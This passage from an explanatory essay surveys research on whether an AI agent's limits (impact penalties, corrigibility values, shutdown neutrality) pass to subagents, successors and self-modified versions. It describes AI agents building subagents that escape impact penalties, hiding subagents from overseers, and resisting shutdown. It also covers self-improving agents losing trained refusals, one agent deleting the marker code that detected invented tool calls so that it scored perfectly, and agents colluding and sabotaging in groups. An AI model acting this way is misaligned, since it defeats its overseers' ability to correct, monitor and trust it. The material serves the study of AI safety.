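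So an agent that values low impact will restrain what it builds, as Yudkowsky expects, provided that "impact" covers everything that results, whoever causes it. Armstrong's older proposal, "twenty billion questions", comes closer to this. It penalizes changes in a long list of facts about the world, and under the inaction baseline, a subagent's changes to those facts add to the penalty just as the agent's own would. An AUP agent keeps its limit and follows it consistently, but the limit covers only the agent's own options, so putting a limit in an agent's values is not enough to bind its subagents.

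### Turner's replies

Turner accepted the problem. He wrote that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and he called this probably the main open challenge in impact measurement. He thought the problem came from a design choice and was therefore more tractable than specifying human values. Another reader suggested that a robust measure would need a theory of responsibility, like the one people use to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase their child breaks. Turner called responsibility a red herring.

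Turner proposed penalizing the agent for becoming much better at achieving its *own* goal. It could make widgets for reward but would be penalized for greatly increasing its ability to make them. In the gridworld, the subagent would at least affect this penalty, because a second robot heading for the blue button raises the task reward that the first can expect. The subagent would also find it harder to behave differently in the imagined future, because the imagined agent would pursue the real agent's goal and so closely resemble it. They would still differ, because the real agent also tries to keep its penalty low, and a subagent could react to that difference. When Turner finished his series of essays on impact in 2020, he gave a 65 percent chance that, for superhuman AI, this approach was better than penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, but only a 25 percent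 chance that any simple formula would prevent catastrophe.

Experiments have not tested whether an agent can escape an impact penalty by building a subagent. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation (AUP) produced cautious behavior in small gridworlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. But as Filan remarked, an agent in the gridworlds can't build massive computers to work for it.

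By the time of that interview, Turner had become less hopeful about AUP for very capable AI. He expected competing companies to keep raising the impact they allowed, and he was more worried that training would produce an AI that didn't pursue the goal its designers had given it. By 2024 he had moved on to other research and judged that the work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He still thought AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with their users before taking high-impact actions, although simply asking them to might be enough.

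*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP by replacing the Q values with any scoring function the designer chooses and adjusting the weight λ while the agent is running. Adjusting λ this way gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur and removes the need to guess λ in advance. Whether the method helps with subagents depends on the scoring function. A function that scores only the agent's own options would miss a subagent, as AUP does, however well λ is set.

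### A theorem for agents that spawn other agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses subagents directly. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and one of the standard requirements is that any agents it builds do so too. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent five separate values and adds them up with weights:

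U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

The agent gives the most weight to waiting for human approval, followed by keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing its task. The weights fall steeply enough that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact. The low-impact term is a form of attainable utility preservation (AUP) for an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. It compares what the agent expects for a set of auxiliary measures if it takes the action with what it expects if it doesn't.

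Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best strategy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, tell the truth and keep its impact to the minimum. A further theorem covers many rounds and an agent that can spawn others, and it allows for values that the agent has learned imperfectly. The probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

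ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, T is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the next round counts relative to the present one.

Even in the best case, the proof requires γ to be below one third unless the designer also caps the rewards. Without either limit, the agent's potential gains in later rounds might outweigh a violation now. But a small γ makes the bound grow quickly. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, the sum in brackets is about 73,000, so ε has to be extremely small for the guarantee to be useful.

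Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new agent inherits the five values. The theorem therefore does not show that the agent would *choose* to build corrigible subagents. In practice, he would hard-wire the values and have each spawned agent copy them word for word. Armstrong's example shows that the copying needs care, because the low-impact term in the copy must refer to the copy's own actions, not its maker's. The agent might also produce another AI without using the spawn action, for example by writing a program that someone else later runs. The agent waits for approval, which gives some protection because a person would have to approve writing the program, but that person would need to recognize that it was an AI.

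Nayebi's February 2026 revision adds an auxiliary measure that penalizes the agent for changing its own values or getting someone else to change them, which gives it a reason not to remove its limits. The revision also adopts the stepwise inaction baseline, under which Armstrong's robot could stand still without a penalty. Nayebi's agent does not depend on the impact penalty to restrain its subagents, because they inherit all five values by definition.

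Without guaranteed inheritance, someone would have to inspect each new agent, and Nayebi proves that no general method can do this for an unlimited future. The proof imagines an agent that runs some program P and does something catastrophic only if P finishes. A perfect inspector could then tell whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi shows that an inspector can efficiently check a fixed number of steps without seeing the agent's private code. But a subagent could pass such an inspection by waiting until the checked steps are over, much as Armstrong's subagent waits two turns before it acts.

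## Limits learned in training: shutdown, self-modifying agents and delegation

Quantilizers and impact penalties are limits that a designer writes down. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought this was the wrong place to start. In the 2016 discussion on Arbital of Yudkowsky's open problems, he proposed that an AI treat the order "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps its user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. People would also reject a plan to build a second AI that goes on to paint the galaxies, so this approach needs no separate rule for successors.

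Christiano argued that only experiments can show which limits are hard to learn, and that hand-written rules have usually done worse than learned ones. He also argued that learning turns a vague philosophical problem into a precise technical one, because researchers can measure whether the AI earns more reward. He wanted researchers to work first on problems that learning cannot address, since later researchers will have better learning algorithms for the rest.

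In the burrito example, however, he felt hopeless about getting an AI to extend the concept correctly to unfamiliar objects. He was more hopeful if people have a process they can run to decide whether an object is a burrito, because the AI then only has to predict the result. For successor AIs, that process would have to distinguish an AI that has limits from one that is only behaving well for now.

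Yudkowsky worried that experiments would not settle the disagreement before the "mission-critical stage," when a failure could be fatal. Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix any misbehavior in simple systems, and if toy models learned a limit perfectly, Yudkowsky would answer that the test problems were just like the training problems. An AI that has never been able to build a capable successor provides little evidence about what it will do once it can. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

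A comment in the same discussion described a small failure of this kind. Researchers had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Adding data on the positions of the robot's joints fixed the problem, but only because people could see where the block really was.

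Developers of language models have mostly taken Christiano's approach, training models on examples and judgments of acceptable behavior rather than giving them a formula for impact.

### Shutdown as a trained limit

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues wrote that a shutdown limit would have to make an AI accept shutdown, pass that behavior on to any new subsystem it creates, and keep it when it modifies itself. They looked for a utility function that would produce all three results but did not find a satisfactory one.

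An ordinary agent is neutral about shutdown only if shutting down early and shutting down late are worth exactly the same to it. If shutting down late becomes slightly better, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it becomes slightly worse, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents whose neutrality would survive such changes. He calls the property POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories." A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley takes this to mean that it chooses between them at random. People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate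 chips over plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint.

Thornley proves that such an agent, if it also meets some conditions he expects of any competent agent, never pays to change the probability of an earlier or later shutdown. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average |
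|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A maximizer compares the averages and resists shutdown. A POST agent instead compares the options one length at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length. Resisting nearly always takes some time, energy or computing power, so Thornley expects a POST agent to allow shutdown in almost every situation, even if its other goals are bad.

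He proposes training this property by reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length, in a setting where it cannot remember its earlier choices. He and his colleagues found that this works in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

An agent might later remove the property, however. Gaps in its preferences could lead it through a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free, and it might fill the gaps to prevent this. Thornley answers that the agent could prevent it equally well by making a plan and sticking to it. This answer removes one reason for dropping the limit, but does not give the agent a reason to keep it.

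Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to build subagents that people can shut down, but he gives two reasons to be less worried. First, an AI can copy itself perfectly by copying its parameters, and the copy will have the limit too. To make an equally capable copy without the limit, the AI would probably have to set up a training process, and it would then have its own alignment problem, because the new agent might not act as the first AI intended. Second, a POST agent gives up nothing to avoid an earlier shutdown, so it would not give up anything to hide what it was building, and people would probably notice.

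The first argument is weaker if training new models is already the AI's job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. The share was below 1 percent in February 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude itself rated the work, using about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and found none that it did with full autonomy.

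An AI in that position already works on a training process, so it doesn't have to set one up to produce a model without the limit. It would still have trouble passing its own goals on to the new model. This difficulty might deter an AI with strong goals, but not one that is just trying to finish a research task and never checks whether the limit carried over.

The second argument has a gap, because POST concerns the length of the agent's *own* life. Suppose the agent can build a subagent that makes ten paperclips in the first step, but people will switch the subagent off if they see it. Hiding it means one fewer paperclip. Hiding it therefore gains the agent nine paperclips, whether the agent itself is shut down after one step or two, so a POST agent would hide it. Armstrong's robot exploited a similar gap, since its impact penalty covered only its own power.

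Even if the agent hides nothing, someone has to notice what it is doing. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read roughly the 50 most urgent. In a company whose agents routinely help train models, another training run would not look suspicious in itself, so automated monitors would have to detect that it left out the limit.

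### Losing a limit by reconsidering it

A trained limit might also disappear without the AI building anything. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues suggested that the skills needed for long tasks could undo it. An agent on a long task has a stack of goals, such as helping the user, fixing a program and rewriting one function. If rewriting the function isn't working, the agent has to step back and try something else. Ideally, it does this as soon as reconsidering some goal in the stack would change what it does next.

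An agent that learned this rule in full generality would apply it to its trained limits too. If examining a limit would lead the agent to abandon it, then examining it would change what the agent does next, so the rule requires the agent to examine it. The agent would lose the limit in the same step that made it better at planning.

The researchers looked for early signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the models had to try solving quadratic equations by factoring, which could not work, and switch to the quadratic formula when necessary. The researchers interrupted them at intervals and asked whether they should change methods. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, as the theory predicts for an agent that roughly follows the rule. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. But the answers varied considerably with the wording of the question,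 which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

In another experiment, the researchers asked models to choose between every pair of six cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When asked whether to remove a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, and GPT-3.5 did not. A third experiment, in which models learned which of three slot machines paid best, found no clear trend among the versions of GPT-4.

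Lucassen and colleagues concluded that both risk factors, stepping back at the right time and giving up unstable preferences, seemed to grow with capability, but they called the results very preliminary. Correcting preferences about cards is also very different from abandoning a limit, because a cycle in those preferences is a mistake in a game with a clear objective. Lucassen has cited people as a counterexample to the theory, since they do useful research but rarely reconsider their highest priorities at the right time. Both models are now several generations old, so the experiments are more useful as a way to test for the problem than as evidence about current systems.

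Benson-Tilsen's argument about deep change does not depend on this mechanism. If a capable mind's goals put pressure on everything in it, no part of that mind lasts unless something keeps it in place. A designer who wants a limit to last therefore has to know what sort of thing can last, and the limit has to help shape the mind's goals so that pursuing them preserves the limit.

Benson-Tilsen himself raised a Bayesian reasoner as a possible counterexample. Its beliefs change constantly as evidence comes in, but its rule for updating them stays the same. He did not think this solved the problem, because he believed that the architecture a designer can write down is not what drives a capable mind, and he expected learning to overturn it soon. One reader found it hard to believe that such a mind would repeatedly rebuild itself completely. Neither had an example of one that had.

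### Agents that change themselves

More recent experiments let AI agents alter their own parameters, notes or code, and some of these agents lost restrictions. Not every such loss is evidence about reflective stability, which concerns what an agent is willing to build. If a limit weakens as a side effect of learning, the agent never made a decision about it. The loss is more direct evidence if the agent was indifferent to the limit when it changed itself, or removed it on purpose.

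Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that an agent can lose its limits by accident. They had a coding agent work through a set of real software problems three times and write down strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before it had any notes, but only 54.4 percent when given them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

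The parameters of the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. This is a problem for Thornley's point about copying, because a perfect copy of a model's parameters may still behave differently if it has different notes. Accepting shutdown is a different limit from refusing harmful requests, and POST might hold up better, but this agent weakened a trained restriction without setting up any training process.

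Shao and colleagues also studied models that train themselves. In one method, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The researchers measured its responses to harmful requests every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and its safety declined gradually throughout. In another case, an agent that operates a computer trained itself on its own failures. It then carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites.

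Nobody had asked for these changes, and the agents did not choose them. The training rewarded success at tasks and gave no weight to refusing, so nothing kept the refusals in place. That fits Benson-Tilsen's conclusion, although the pressure came from a training procedure rather than from goals inside a powerful mind.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to an AI choosing its successor. It uses tests in place of the proofs that earlier theoretical designs required. The system starts with one coding agent, which studies logs of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. It then picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring, and repeats the process. After 80 rounds, the best agent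 solved 50 percent of the software problems, up from 20 percent at the start.

The agents rewrote their tools and working methods, but the language model inside them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. They therefore could not change any limits the model had learned in training.

In a separate run of 150 rounds, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in the agents. The model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without using any tool. To detect this, they had the agent's program add special markers to its record of every real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers instructed the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for them.

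One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by deleting the code that recorded the markers. The check then found nothing, but the model could still invent tool calls.

Indifference seems the best description of this edit. Breaking the instruction did not lower the agent's score, much as nothing in a satisficer's rule counts against building a maximizer. The edit was not wear and tear, because the instruction was explicit. It is also hard to call it a deliberate escape, because the agent could not see the check, and a comment in its new code described the change as a switch to a more structured format. However, the researchers found that agents gamed the score more often when the checking code was visible. Some of those agents may have done it on purpose, though a search that favors high scores could produce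 the same pattern without any intention to cheat.

The system did reliably preserve one property, the ability to edit code, because it discarded every agent that lacked it. A designer could add a limit to the same entry test. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving the system a part that it cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. Either safeguard would be only as good as its test, and the agent with the perfect score showed that an agent can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check.

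Testing each new version also requires a pause between versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes several successors to this design, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. A designer would have to check such an agent continuously.

### Agents that direct other agents

Developers can also keep the limits outside the agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent had instructions to divide the work among the other 999. The developers supplied 60 statements to prove and some lemmas from an earlier proof, but no researcher steered the team.

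Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A gateway connected it to the language model, a shared database and a shared store of code. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterward.

The lead therefore could not decide whether its helpers had limits. If it had told one of them to look up a proof online, the helper would have had no internet connection. Nayebi's theorem assumes that every new agent inherits its maker's values, and the developers achieved something similar here by putting every agent in the same kind of restricted environment. This protects people even if the lead is indifferent to the limits, but it gives no evidence about whether the lead would have imposed them itself.

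This arrangement suits theorem proving because the agents need nothing from outside. But agents that do AI research have to run experiments and train models, and a model they train may later run somewhere with weaker restrictions.

Restricting each agent separately also does not determine how a group of them will behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and result, and do worse as long-lived peers with goals of their own. Anthropic warned that quirks that are harmless in one agent might combine to produce unwanted results across many agents. In an early theoretical example, Armstrong's two car-painting AIs each stayed within their own impact limits, but together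 they repainted the town.
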